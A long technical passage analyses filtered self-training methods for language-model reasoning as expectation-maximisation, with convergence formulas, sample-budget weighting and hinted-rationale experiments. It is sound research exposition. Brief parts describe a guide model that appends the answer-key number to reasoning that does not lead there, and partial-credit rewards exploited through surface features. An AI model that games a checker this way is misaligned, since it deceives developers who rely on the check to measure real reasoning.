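In the two-option example, half of all attempts fail through luck that no policy can remove. Ordinary mathematics training is different because a program compares a written answer with an answer key, so all of the chance lies in the model's own sampling. If we treat each complete attempt as one action, Q is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, so action-influence is (1 − p) / p. For the bakery problem, with p = 0.5, action-influence is 1, so the relative improvement is 100% and the success probability rises from 0.5 to 1 in a single round. The slow case is a better model of an agent in an unpredictable environment, or of a filter that sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same attempt.

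These results assume that the model reproduces the success-conditioned policy exactly. When the fit is imperfect, one bound from Russo puts the trained model's success rate in text generation within √(Δ/2) of the success-conditioned policy's, where Δ is the extra prediction loss over a whole successful attempt. The bound is loose for long rationales. An extra loss of 0.001 per token over 500 tokens gives Δ = 0.5, which allows a gap of 50 percentage points. To guarantee any improvement in the two-option example, Δ would have to be below 0.000000005.

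### Repeating the update

For one-step problems there is a simple formula for the result of many rounds. Let option i have initial probability w_i and acceptance rate r_i, the chance that an attempt using it passes the filter. One exact round multiplies every probability by its acceptance rate and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the acceptance rates stay the same, the next round does this again. After k rounds,

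probability of option i = w_i r_i^k / Σ_j w_j r_j^k.

Rescaling affects all options equally, so the odds between any two options change by the ratio of their acceptance rates each round. In Russo's example that ratio is 0.505 / 0.495, or about 1.02. The following values come from the formula:

| Rounds | Probability of the better option | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.50000 |
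| 1 | 50.5% | 0.50005 |
| 10 | 55.0% | 0.50050 |
| 55 | 75.0% | 0.50250 |
| 110 | 90.0% | 0.50400 |
| 230 | 99.0% | 0.50490 |

Brun and Sun turn this formula into a general rate. For one-step problems, success conditioning gets within ε of the best achievable success rate in on the order of log(1/ε) rounds. The exact count depends on how much of the initial probability lies on the best options and on the ratio between the best and second-best acceptance rates. For Russo's example and ε = 0.0001, their bound is 461 rounds, about twice the 230 that the formula gives. When the best and second-best rates are very close, that bound becomes very large, so they also prove a bound of order 1/ε that does not depend on the ratio.

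A rare option takes surprisingly few rounds to catch up. Suppose an option starts with a probability of one in a million and has an acceptance rate of 0.9, while everything else has a rate of 0.6. Its odds grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, so after 35 rounds it is more likely than all the alternatives combined. This assumes exact updates, and a loop with few samples would probably never draw the option.

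Problems with several steps are harder, because an early action's chance of success depends on later actions that are also changing. Brun and Sun still prove convergence to the best policy that uses only actions to which the initial policy gives a probability above zero. Their rate for such problems requires discounting, in which later rewards count for less. The number of rounds is then at most of order 1/ε^p, where the exponent p (unrelated to the success probability) is at least 1 and can be arbitrarily large. Filtered self-training usually gives one undiscounted reward at the end of an attempt. If we treat each token as a step, the theorem guarantees convergence but this rate does not apply.

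By comparison, standard planning algorithms that choose the best action outright need on the order of log(1/ε) rounds even in discounted problems. Brun and Sun see some benefit in the slower method because it avoids abrupt changes and continues to choose among several actions, so a developer can keep estimating their values by sampling.

An earlier paper, *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021), analyzes the same update under different premises. It proves that the method, which Peters and Schaal had used on robot arms, reaches a global optimum if every reward is positive, the initial policy gives every action some probability, and the policy can change in each state independently (no function approximation). The proof also covers continuous actions, such as motor commands. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error eventually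 shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The result does not specify how soon this begins, but Brun and Sun's explicit counts do.

Štrupl and colleagues illustrated the theorem with an agent that walks through a grid of four rooms. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.001 for any other move, which kept every reward positive. The error, averaged over 100 random initial policies, declined smoothly. A pass-or-fail filter violates their assumption that rewards are positive because it gives failures zero. Brun and Sun allow zero rewards as long as the initial policy has some chance of success from every state. Neither proof covers a neural network that shares parameters between states. For such a network, Štrupl and colleagues expect a local optimum at best.

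### When one round is enough

A deterministic filter either always accepts or always rejects a given complete solution, so each solution's acceptance rate is 1 or 0. Raising these rates to a higher power doesn't change them, so exact EM with a tabular model finishes in one round.

Suppose a model writes three correct solutions to a problem, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The remaining half of its attempts are wrong. Exact EM removes the wrong attempts and divides the other probabilities by 0.5:

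| Solution | Before training | After one round | After any later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All wrong attempts | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the next round every attempt passes, so the accepted attempts have the same distribution as the model, and refitting leaves it unchanged. A is still twice as likely as B and six times as likely as C. Any mixture of the three would pass every time, but this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

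The slow progress in Russo's example is consistent with this because the two cases treat acceptance rates differently. If A and B were broad methods rather than complete texts, each might sometimes fail because of arithmetic slips. A tabular model would learn to reproduce only the correct executions of each method, so both acceptance rates would reach 1 after one round. The odds between methods would keep shifting only if training could not remove the slips.

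Exact EM therefore does not predict that a loop will gradually settle on one solution. If A's share grows from 60% to 90% over several rounds, one of the premises has failed. Low-temperature sampling is enough to cause this. Suppose each solution is a single token and the developer samples at a temperature of 0.7, the setting that Singh and colleagues used for their longer solutions. Each round then raises the odds between A and B to the power 1/0.7. Odds of 2:1 become 2.7:1 after one round, 4.1:1 after two and 7.5:1 after three, even though the filter treats both solutions alike.

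Exact EM also produces no improvement after the first round. OptProver's largest gain came in the first round, but its later gains must come from something the idealised model omits. Sampling again may find solutions that earlier samples missed, further training may complete an unfinished fit, and training on one problem may help with another.

### The limit of the initial support

The exact update multiplies old probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero. Brun and Sun therefore prove convergence only to the best policy on the initial support. This restriction rules out almost nothing for a language model, so it does not prove that filtered self-training cannot teach a model anything new. The model gives every token, and so every string up to its maximum length, a probability above zero. If any such string passes the filter, a perfect policy lies within the support.

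Taken literally, the theory overstates what self-training can achieve. Exact EM with a tabular model would raise a success probability of 10⁻³⁰ to 1 in a single round, but a real loop would never draw the successful attempt. Even if the probability were one in a million, 64 samples would have about a 0.006% chance of including a success. This practical limit is gradual and depends on the number of samples. Truncated sampling, however, puts a hard limit on the training data. If a developer allows only the 40 most likely tokens at each position, the loop can never draw a solution that needs a token outside those 40.

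Russo's trust region would not stop an exact loop from adopting a rare solution, even though the chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in rare actions. If the divergence is limited to 1, the new policy can raise an action's probability from one in a million to about 0.1%, whereas the same limit on the KL divergence from the old policy would allow about 9.5%. In success conditioning, though, the limit is not fixed but depends on action-influence. If the rare action is the only one that succeeds, action-influence is almost a million, and the policy can move to that action completely. A real loop fails to adopt the rare solution because it has too few samples.

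Because a neural network shares parameters across problems, training on successes from easier problems may raise its chance of solving a harder one until a few samples are likely to include a solution. This can't happen in a tabular model, where training on one problem leaves all the others unchanged. None of these convergence theorems predicts how often it happens in neural networks, so whether self-training loops add abilities is an empirical question.

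Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which also relies on automatic checks but usually learns from failures as well as successes. Researchers often compare models by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model should match the trained model's pass@k when k is large. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that earlier experiments found this pattern, and that whether training adds new abilities is still debated.

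Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tracked which questions gained or lost a verified solution after this kind of training. At the sampling budgets they used, more questions lost a solution than gained one. In some of the trained models, average token-level entropy rose even though the final answers became more concentrated. A solution counted as lost if it no longer appeared in the samples, so its probability may have become very small without reaching zero.

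*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the boundary can move. It counts an ability as new if a previously unsolved problem becomes solvable with the same large number of samples. Standard training struggles to achieve this because the problems that most need new reasoning patterns produce no successes to learn from. The paper proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. This is compatible with the support theorem, since a solution can start with a probability that is negligible but not zero and become common. For anyone using the model, that is a new ability, even though training only raised the probability of a string the model could already produce.

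## Problems on which no sample succeeds

Exact EM has unlimited samples, so every problem with p(x) above zero contributes accepted attempts. A real loop draws a limited number, often between 4 and 64 per problem. On some problems they all fail, and those problems add nothing to the fine-tuning set in that round. This happens far more often on hard problems than on easy ones, so the accepted attempts underrepresent them. As a result, a loop that weights problems equally no longer optimizes the average of log p(x).

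### Data that go missing by difficulty

If each sample succeeds with probability p, all N samples fail with probability (1 − p)^N. With 16 samples, this almost never happens at p = 0.5, but it happens 5% of the time at p = 0.17, 19% at p = 0.1, and 85% at p = 0.01. A run of failures is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot solve a problem.

Suppose a training set has 500 problems with p = 0.5 and 500 with p = 0.01. After 16 samples each, nearly all of the easier problems have at least one success, but only about 74 of the harder ones do. Harder problems make up half of the training set but only 13% of the problems with a successful sample.

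EM handles missing data, but it assumes that only the latent variable is missing. In the coin example, nobody recorded which coin produced each set of tosses, but the tosses stayed in the data. When a problem has no accepted attempt, the loop loses the observed answer as well. This is like throwing away sets of tosses, most often the ones that are improbable under the current bias estimates.

A loop that pools its accepted attempts does not have this bias. The expected number of successes on a problem is Np, which already accounts for rounds with none, so zero-success problems add noise but do not change the expected direction of the first step. However, the pooled objective itself gives hard problems very little weight. In the example, the harder half would supply about 80 of 4,080 accepted attempts, or 2%.

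### The objective with N samples

Suppose K of the N attempts at a problem succeed, and the loop averages the scores of those K attempts, or skips the problem if K is zero. Each success is a posterior sample, so whenever there is at least one, the expected average is ∇ log p. At least one success occurs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected update over all rounds is therefore

[1 − (1 − p)^N] ∇ log p = ( [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p ) ∇p.

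The fraction in front of ∇p is the problem's weight. It equals the sum 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(N−1), and integrating that sum over p gives the objective:

h_N(p) = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + … + (1 − p)^N / N ].

This is the series for log p from earlier, cut off after N terms. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that averaging over successes gives an unbiased estimate of this truncated objective's gradient. The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that k samples all fail, so the gradient is the sum of the gradients of pass@1 through pass@N, weighted by 1, 1/2, …, 1/N. With N = 1, the objective is the expected reward, apart from a constant, and as N grows it approaches log p.

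At p = 0.01 and N = 16, at least one success appears 14.9% of the time, so the weight is 14.9. The true log-likelihood has a weight of 1/p = 100. The formula gives these weights for other cases:

| p | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 14.9 | 47.4 | 92.4 | 100 |
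| 0.001 | 4.0 | 15.9 | 62.0 | 226 | 1,000 |

No weight can exceed N. With N = 16 samples, a problem at p = 0.001 gets almost the same weight in the loop as one at p = 0.01, although the first problem has ten times the weight in the log-likelihood.

Additional samples therefore help this estimator more than they help REINFORCE. In REINFORCE they reduce the noise in the gradient of a fixed objective, whereas here they also move the objective closer to the log-likelihood. The practical version of MaxRL subtracts the average score of all N attempts to reduce noise, and skips a problem if no attempt succeeds. Skipping these problems makes the estimator unbiased for N − 1 terms instead of N.

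The rejection-sampling rule of Lee and colleagues leads to the same objective, with their limit of M tries in place of N.

### The price of losing a problem

Davis and Recht write the same objective in a form that shows how it differs from the logarithm:

h(p) = log p + H_N + Σ_{r>N} (1 − p)^r / r,

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Adding H_N shifts the whole curve up without affecting its gradient. As p approaches zero, log p falls without limit, but the sum at the end rises without limit and cancels it. The objective therefore runs from 0 at p = 0 to H_N at p = 1.

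With 16 samples, H_N is 3.38, so a problem that goes from certain success to certain failure lowers the total by 3.38 but lowers the true log-likelihood by an infinite amount. This maximum drop grows slowly with the number of samples and is only 6.12 at N = 256.

This removes the lower bound that exact EM with equal weighting places on each p(x), so the loop can trade a problem away.

This calculation is illustrative, not a published result. It uses the earlier one-parameter model, in which a is the probability of using method A rather than method B, and follows the expected update in small steps. Suppose that only method A solves 20 of the problems and only method B solves one more, the odd problem. The average of log p(x) is highest at a = 20/21, where the odd problem's success probability is 4.8%. With N = 16 samples, the odd problem's weight is at most 16, while each of the other 20 has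 a weight of at least 1. Together, those 20 always raise a more than the odd problem lowers it, so a rises to 1 and the odd problem's success probability falls to zero. In this model, the same happens whenever method A solves at least N problems and method B solves only the odd one.

### Keeping the last success

In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) describe STaR as a biased form of stochastic EM that gives too little weight to difficult examples when its hinted retries fail. They attribute this bias to STaR's derivation from expected reward and warn that the model may never learn to solve the questions it currently fails.

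Their alternative, TRICE, stores one rationale for every training problem. It works as follows:

1. Fill the memory with one rationale per problem, using a prompt that may include the correct answer.
2. Take a small batch of problems and sample one new rationale for each from the current model.
3. If the new rationale reaches the right answer, store it in place of the old one. Otherwise keep the old one.
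4. Update the model on the correct rationales now in memory for that batch, skipping any problem that has none.

This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which samples from a distribution by repeatedly updating a current sample under a rule that leaves the distribution unchanged. If the stored rationale came from the posterior and the model stayed fixed, the rationale stored after step 3 would also be a posterior sample. Every problem with a correct rationale in memory counts once, however low its p(x), as the log-likelihood requires.

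The drawback is that the stored rationale may be old. A problem with success probability p yields a new success once every 1/p visits on average, so a problem with p = 0.01 keeps the same rationale for about 100 visits while the model changes. The rationale then comes from the posterior of an earlier model. Phan and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small when successes are frequent or the model changes slowly, but a hard problem early in training may meet neither condition.

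TRICE can also learn from failures through a control variate, a term that averages to zero but cancels some of the noise in the gradient. The full method subtracts a multiple of the new attempt's score, and sets that multiple by how often the model succeeds on the rest of the batch. A new success then gets less weight, and a failure pushes the model away from that attempt. As training accuracy approaches 100%, the gradient noise goes to zero.

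Phan and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They left its weights fixed and trained only a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt. One test used BIG-Bench Hard, 27 difficult reasoning tasks, most with 150 training and 100 test problems. The other used GSM8K, with 7,473 training problems. In the table, a rationale counts as valid if it reaches the right answer, even if its reasoning is unsound.

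| Method | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy | Training problems with a valid rationale | GSM8K accuracy | Training problems with a valid rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 91.6% | 53.5% | 80.2% |
| Rejection sampling, 4 attempts | 64.6% | not reported | 77.9% | not reported |
| TRICE without control variate | 67.8% | 98.7% | 72.8% | 98.9% |
| TRICE with control variate | 72.8% | 98.8% | 74.7% | 98.8% |

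STaR left out 8.4% of the BIG-Bench Hard training problems and almost a fifth of the GSM8K problems, while TRICE left out just over 1% of each. Coverage cannot explain the whole difference in accuracy, because STaR also uses greedy decoding and trains for many steps on one fixed set of rationales.

Rejection sampling, a closer comparison, scored 3.2 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard than TRICE without the control variate. More than half of that gap comes from one task about geometric shapes, on which rejection sampling scored 48% and TRICE 99%. Adding the control variate raised TRICE's score by 5.0 points, so learning from failures contributed more to the average than keeping old successes did.

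On GSM8K the order reversed. Rejection sampling scored 77.9%, while the full version of TRICE scored 74.7% when it started from examples the model had generated itself and 77.7% when it started from human-written ones. The two methods used about the same compute per step, because rejection sampling made four attempts at each problem but used a quarter as many problems. TRICE reached high accuracy on the training problems much sooner, but this did not carry over to the test set. Perhaps four attempts produced at least one success on most GSM8K problems, so the stored rationales helped little and did some harm because they were old.

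### Spending more samples on hard problems

The obvious remedy is to draw more samples. If each sample succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p samples, or roughly 300 at p = 0.01 and 3,000 at p = 0.001. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math solved 26.5% of a set of mathematics problems with one sample and 81.3% with 256. They concluded that most missing successes result from too few samples rather than a limit of the model.

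That conclusion partly depends on the choice of problems. As Xiong and colleagues note, developers often select training problems of moderate difficulty, such as those a model solves in two to five of eight attempts. A problem with p = 0.01 would pass that selection about 0.3% of the time. Extra samples can recover much of what is missing from such a set, but not the problems the developer has already removed.

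Drawing 256 samples for every problem is wasteful, since an easy problem needs only a few. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, worked out how to divide a fixed total. If problem i gets n_i samples, the noise it adds to the gradient is at most

G_i² / (p_i n_i),

where G_i² is the average squared length of the gradient over accepted attempts. The sum of these terms is smallest when n_i is proportional to G_i / √p_i. With equal gradient lengths, a problem at p = 0.1 would get three times as many samples as one at p = 0.9, and a problem at p = 0.01 about nine and a half times as many.

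Yao and colleagues then changed the rule to limit the number of samples drawn for problems that are far too hard for the model or have a wrong reference answer. Their method, GVM-RAFT, sets n_i in proportion to G_i / √(p_i + 0.001/p_i). When gradient lengths are equal, the number of samples now rises as problems get harder, peaks near p = 0.03, and then falls towards zero. A problem at p = 0.001 gets slightly fewer samples than one at p = 0.9.

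The method estimates p_i from a first pass of, for example, 8 or 32 attempts. With 32 attempts, the lowest estimate above zero is 1/32, which is almost exactly at the peak. In practice, then, a problem gets more samples the fewer successes it had in the first pass, unless it had none, and then it gets no further samples. A problem with p = 0.01 has no successes in a first pass of 8 attempts about 92% of the time.

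Yao and colleagues compared GVM-RAFT with a version that gives every problem the same number of samples. GVM-RAFT raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6% with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, but only from 49.06% to 49.13% with the 7-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model, it needed a quarter to half as many update steps. The step count overstates the saving, because GVM-RAFT adds a first sampling pass, which used 8 attempts per problem with this model before a second pass that averaged another 8.

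Xiong and colleagues object that a two-stage method like this one discards the problems that most need attention. One version of their Reinforce-Ada instead keeps a running estimate, p, of each problem's success rate. It counts recent attempts more heavily and adds a few imaginary successes and failures so that the estimate never reaches zero. With one of each, for example, a problem with 16 straight failures would have an estimate of 1/18, or 5.6%, and would continue to receive extra samples. The method allocates samples in proportion to 1/√p and weights the gradient by another 1/√p, and the product is the 1/p weight that the log-likelihood requires. Allocating samples in proportion to 1/p alone could use too many on the hardest problems.

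Another version samples each problem until it has a set number of successes. Davis and Recht showed that this kind of rule targets log p exactly. It needs an average of 1/p attempts per success, so a problem with a one-in-a-million success rate would take about a million attempts for each success. Any practical loop must cap the number of attempts, which brings the truncation back. Xiong and colleagues report that Reinforce-Ada converged up to twice as fast as GRPO with the same total number of samples, which is stronger evidence of efficiency than a count of update steps.

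### Reweighting the successes that appear

Another remedy, which takes less compute, is to keep the number of samples fixed and give rare successes more weight. This has no effect in a round without a success, because there is nothing to weight. It also underestimates difficulty when a success appears. One success in 16 attempts gives an estimated success rate of p = 0.0625 and therefore a weight of 1/p = 16, even if the true p is 0.01 and the correct weight is 100.

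If the developer knew p, they could restore the log-likelihood gradient on average by multiplying the average score by 1/0.149, or about 6.7, whenever a success appeared. But 85% of rounds would still contribute nothing, and the other 15% would produce updates 6.7 times as large, based on one or two attempts. Large weights would also magnify the effect of any rare success that reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

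How training weights problems can affect which ones the model solves later. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tracked the share of training problems solved at least once in 128 attempts for the 360-million-parameter model, and in 16 attempts for the two Qwen3 models. For all three models, the share was higher under MaxRL than under GRPO, and the gap persisted as training continued. GRPO and RLOO pushed success probabilities on individual problems towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread out.

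This fits the bounded objective. A larger weight on a rare success raises the success probability p on that problem, which makes another success more likely in the next round. The process requires a first success, either on the problem itself or on a related one where training also improves performance on this problem.

In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a model on formal verification, where a program must come with a proof that software can check, and found no large or consistent difference in final performance between weights like MaxRL's and GRPO's. These early exploratory runs lacked proper controls, so they are weaker evidence than the MaxRL comparisons, but they suggest that the benefit of weights like MaxRL's may vary by task.

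### When the success probability is effectively zero

No choice of weights helps if the loop never samples a success. Davis and Recht argue more generally that fine-tuning on correct answers cannot make progress if neither the model nor the developer can produce any. Showing the model the answer is one way to obtain a rationale for such a problem. Otherwise the developer needs a filter that detects partial progress, or a way to raise p by training on other problems.

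*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to rewards between 0 and 1. Its method, TailRL, treats each reward threshold as a separate pass-or-fail test and maximizes the average log-probability of passing. With N samples, each threshold gets the same truncated weight as before, except that p is now the chance of exceeding that threshold. An attempt that fails at the highest threshold may still be one of the few that pass at a lower one.

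They tested this on mazes written as text. Only a shortest path to the goal earned the full reward of 1, but a path that ended near the goal earned part of it. They varied the amount of earlier training to produce starting models that found a shortest path between about 1% and 0.01% of the time. At 0.01%, 16 attempts include a shortest path for only about one maze in 625. GRPO and RLOO failed to improve reliably from the weakest starting models, while TailRL improved. All three methods received the same partial rewards, so partial credit alone was not enough for reliable improvement. When the starting model succeeded more often, the methods differed less.

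A second test involved successes that were uncommon but not extremely rare. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to rewrite slow programs to run faster. At the start, 74.4% of its attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Copying the original program earned a safe reward of 1. GRPO and RLOO settled on copying, so more than 98% of their attempts passed the tests, but their average reward stayed just below 1. Ramasubramanian and colleagues report an average reward of 2.92 for TailRL, which produced more incorrect programs but also many more fast ones. In this test, 16 samples often included a faster program, and the methods differed in how much they learned from it.

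Partial credit can also lower final performance, as it repeatedly did in Yang's verification experiments when it rewarded surface features such as a properly closed code block or a required clause. Those runs also lacked matched controls, but the contrast with the mazes is plausible. A maze path that ends closer to the goal is usually nearly right, whereas a program can have every required clause and still be far from a valid proof.

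Yang made more progress by raising the success rate p first. The starting model, with 3 billion parameters, produced a verified solution only 0.4% of the time, and reinforcement learning on it failed for lack of successes. Several rounds of filtered self-training on attempts that the proof checker accepted raised the rate to 26.6%. If every problem had the average success rate, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would have risen from 3% to 92%. Reinforcement learning on problems that the model itself proposed then raised the rate to 81.5%. This was a single training run. The model probably solved a few problems fairly often at the start and many never, with an average of 0.4%. Self-training could start from those few because what the model learned from them also helped on others.

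## Rationales written with the answer in view

When every sample for a problem fails, the developer can use hinted sampling, which means putting the correct answer in the prompt and asking the model for a rationale that leads to it. STaR does this when it retries questions the model got wrong. Zelikman and colleagues showed the model worked examples with the correct answer marked, such as "grocery cart" for a question about where people put grapes just before checking out. The model then explains the marked answer to the question it missed, and the developer deletes the mark before fine-tuning. In EM terms, this E-step samples from the wrong distribution.

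### The posterior and its substitute

The posterior over rationales covers only the model's unaided attempts that end in the right answer. The hinted distribution comes from a model that sees the answer before it writes anything. The two would match if the model used the hint only as information about how its own attempt would end, but it may also argue backwards from the answer or simply assert it.

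Let q(z | x, y) be the distribution of hinted rationales that pass the filter. The importance weight that would correct each one is

w(z) = P(z | x, y; θ) / q(z | x, y) = P(z, y | x; θ) / [ p(x) q(z | x, y) ].

Multiplying each rationale's score by w(z) and averaging over hinted samples gives the posterior average that EM requires, as long as the hinted model can write any rationale that the unaided model can.

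The following numbers are illustrative, not a published result. Suppose a weak model solves the bakery problem 1% of the time, and its successes are of three kinds:

| Rationale | Share of unaided successes (posterior) | Share of hinted successes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies 6 × 14 directly | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Splits the product | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Asserts that 25 rolls remain | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |

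Without the weights, fine-tuning teaches the model to assert the answer most of the time. The filter can't prevent this because all three kinds of rationale end in 25. Lee and colleagues justify the filter by pointing out that every posterior sample has the right answer, so checking the answer enforces the posterior's support, which is the set of rationales with a probability above zero. But the check doesn't correct the relative probabilities of those rationales. They are already correct when the samples come from the question alone, so filtering is enough for EM in that case, but a hinted prompt distorts them and the filter doesn't undo the distortion.

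### What happens to the guarantee

Chiu's blog post *What objective is STaR optimizing?* connects hinted sampling to the lower bound L(q, θ), which we can also write as

L(q, θ) = E_q[ log P(y | x, z; θ) ] − KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x; θ) ).

The bound's first term rewards rationales that make the answer likely, and its second penalizes rationales the model would be unlikely to write from the question alone. Chiu concludes that STaR with hints optimizes this bound, except that it filters on a sampled answer instead of weighting each rationale by P(y | x, z; θ).

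That is a fair description of the M-step, because fine-tuning on hinted rationales does raise L for the hinted q. But EM also needs an E-step that makes L equal to the log-likelihood, and a hinted prompt leaves a gap of KL(q ‖ posterior) between them. The most that a non-decreasing L can then guarantee is

log p(x) after the round ≥ log p(x) before the round − KL( q ‖ old posterior ).

In the bakery table, the divergence is 1.03, so the success probability could fall to 36% of its old value without violating the guarantee. A tabular model would avoid this drop, but a model with shared parameters might not.

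The earlier example of a coin tossed twice, where the filter accepts matching pairs, can also illustrate how the log-likelihood can fall. At θ = 0.3, a match has probability 0.58, and 16% of matches are double heads. Suppose a sampler given a hint to produce a match generates double heads and double tails equally often, so every sample passes the filter. Refitting on these samples moves θ to 0.5, which raises the bound from −0.868 to −0.693 but lowers the log-likelihood from −0.545 to −0.693. The probability of a match drops to 0.50. Weighting the same samples by 0.31 for double heads and 1.69 for double tails would have given the exact EM step, which raises the probability of a match to 0.74.

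Zelikman and colleagues suggested viewing hinted sampling as an off-policy estimate of expected reward, meaning one based on samples from a different distribution. Such an estimate normally includes an importance weight, which STaR omits. STaR limits the resulting error by using hints only after the model fails without them. Chiu notes that this keeps more of the training text close to what the model would write unaided.

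### STaR with and without hints

The 2022 STaR experiments with GPT-J suggest that hints help most on problems the model would otherwise not solve for many rounds. In one test, the model added two numbers, writing out each column's sum and carry before the result. Before training, it solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums. One round of fine-tuning with hints raised this to 32%. Accuracy also improved on several lengths at once, whereas without hints the model made little progress on numbers of one length until it did well on numbers one digit shorter. STaR reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without rationales.

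Addition is well suited to hinted sampling. Each sum has essentially one correct set of column sums and carries, and a mistake in them usually leads to a wrong result, even with a hint. Filtering on the answer therefore also checks most of the rationale, so the hinted distribution can differ only slightly from the posterior.

CommonsenseQA constrains rationales less, because many explanations can precede the right choice among five. Hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. They also raised the share of training problems with an accepted rationale from 69.7% to 86.7%. Half of that increase came from hinted rationales, and half from problems the model now solved without a hint. So training on hinted rationales probably improved the model's unaided attempts too, although this comparison doesn't show whether it reasoned better or guessed better.

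On GSM8K, accuracy was 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, and the hinted version trained for ten more rounds. Giving GPT-J the final number rarely helped it find the steps leading there. It had failed on more than 70% of the training problems, but hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training set.

### Always showing the answer

Lee and colleagues tested a simpler scheme that skips the unaided attempt and shows the model the answer every time. They call it prompt posterior sampling, though the prompt only approximates the posterior. They chose tasks in which the model predicts a human rating. Revealing the rating in the prompt strongly guides what the rationale should say. The pre-trained models were also poor at these tasks, which left much room to improve. They avoided complex mathematics because they expected the final answer to help little there.

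The HelpSteer2 dataset has human ratings of chatbot responses on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and Summarize from Feedback has ratings of summaries on four. The hint was an instruction to evaluate the text as if it had received the human score. Testing five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each quality gave 45 comparisons. Always showing the answer gave the highest accuracy in 22 of 25 on HelpSteer2 and in 15 of 20 on Summarize from Feedback, with one tie. STaR was the most accurate in the rest. Rejection sampling with one attempt per problem was never the most accurate.

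On HelpSteer2, always showing the answer beat rejection sampling by a median of 14.5 percentage points but STaR by only 0.8, so most of the benefit came from using hints at all. In the experiment that Lee and colleagues describe in detail, STaR had more accepted rationales, so they attribute the remaining difference to the quality of the rationales rather than their number.

Rejection sampling draws from the true posterior, yet it did much worse than either hinted method. Allowing up to five attempts sometimes helped, but the gap remained large. This is consistent with the theory because EM uses the current model's posterior. If that model is poor at predicting how people rate summaries, its successful rationales may reach the right answer by luck and give unhelpful explanations. Hinted rationales can then teach the model more, despite being a biased sample, because they contain new information.

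Accuracy on these tasks is also a weak test of reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the coherence of summaries rose from 5.1% to 73.0%. Part of a gain that large may come from learning which scores human raters usually give, and a model can learn that from the hinted answers even if the rationales are empty justifications.

### When the hinted sampler is trained too

An obvious way to close the gap between the hinted distribution and the posterior is to train the hinted sampler, and to correct for the gap with importance weights in the meantime. Phan and colleagues tried this before settling on TRICE, using reweighted wake-sleep, a method that trains two models together. One of them, the guide, sees the question and the answer and writes several rationales. Each rationale gets an importance weight, rescaled so that the weights for one problem sum to one. Both the guide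 and the main model then train on the weighted rationales.

Some runs ended with rationales of length zero. The weight of a correct rationale is a product over its tokens,

w(z) ∝ Π_t [ P(z_t | x, earlier tokens) / q(z_t | x, y, earlier tokens) ],

and this product tends to favour short texts. Under the guide's own distribution each ratio averages exactly 1. But if the two models disagree, most ratios are slightly below 1 and a few rare ones are far above it. A small sample usually misses enough of the rare ones for long texts to look worse than they are.

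Suppose each token's ratio is 0.9 with probability 99% and 10.9 with probability 1%, which averages to 1. A typical 20-token rationale has no large ratios, so its weight is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A typical 100-token rationale has one, so its weight is 10.9 × 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.0003. The average weight is 1 at both lengths, but in a handful of samples the short rationale usually gets nearly 400 times the weight of the long one. Training with those weights makes the next rationales shorter, and repeating the process shrinks them until they are empty.

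Careful initialization and learning-rate tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the guide failed in a second way. It learned to write almost exactly what the main model would write from the question alone, then added the correct answer whether or not it followed from the reasoning. In one example, someone buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. Both models wrongly calculated a loss of $10,000. The main model gave that as its answer, but the guide wrote 70,000, the answer in the key.

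Phan and colleagues measured where the guide and the main model differed. Up to the start of the final answer, the KL divergence between them was about 0.61 nats (units of natural logarithm). In the final answer it was about 42.5 nats, so the guide's answers were typically more than 10¹⁸ times as likely under the guide as under the main model. The guide was copying the answer rather than reasoning towards it. An exact weight for such a rationale would be almost zero, but rescaling compares it only with the other samples for that problem. If they all have copied answers, one of them can still get a large share of the weight.

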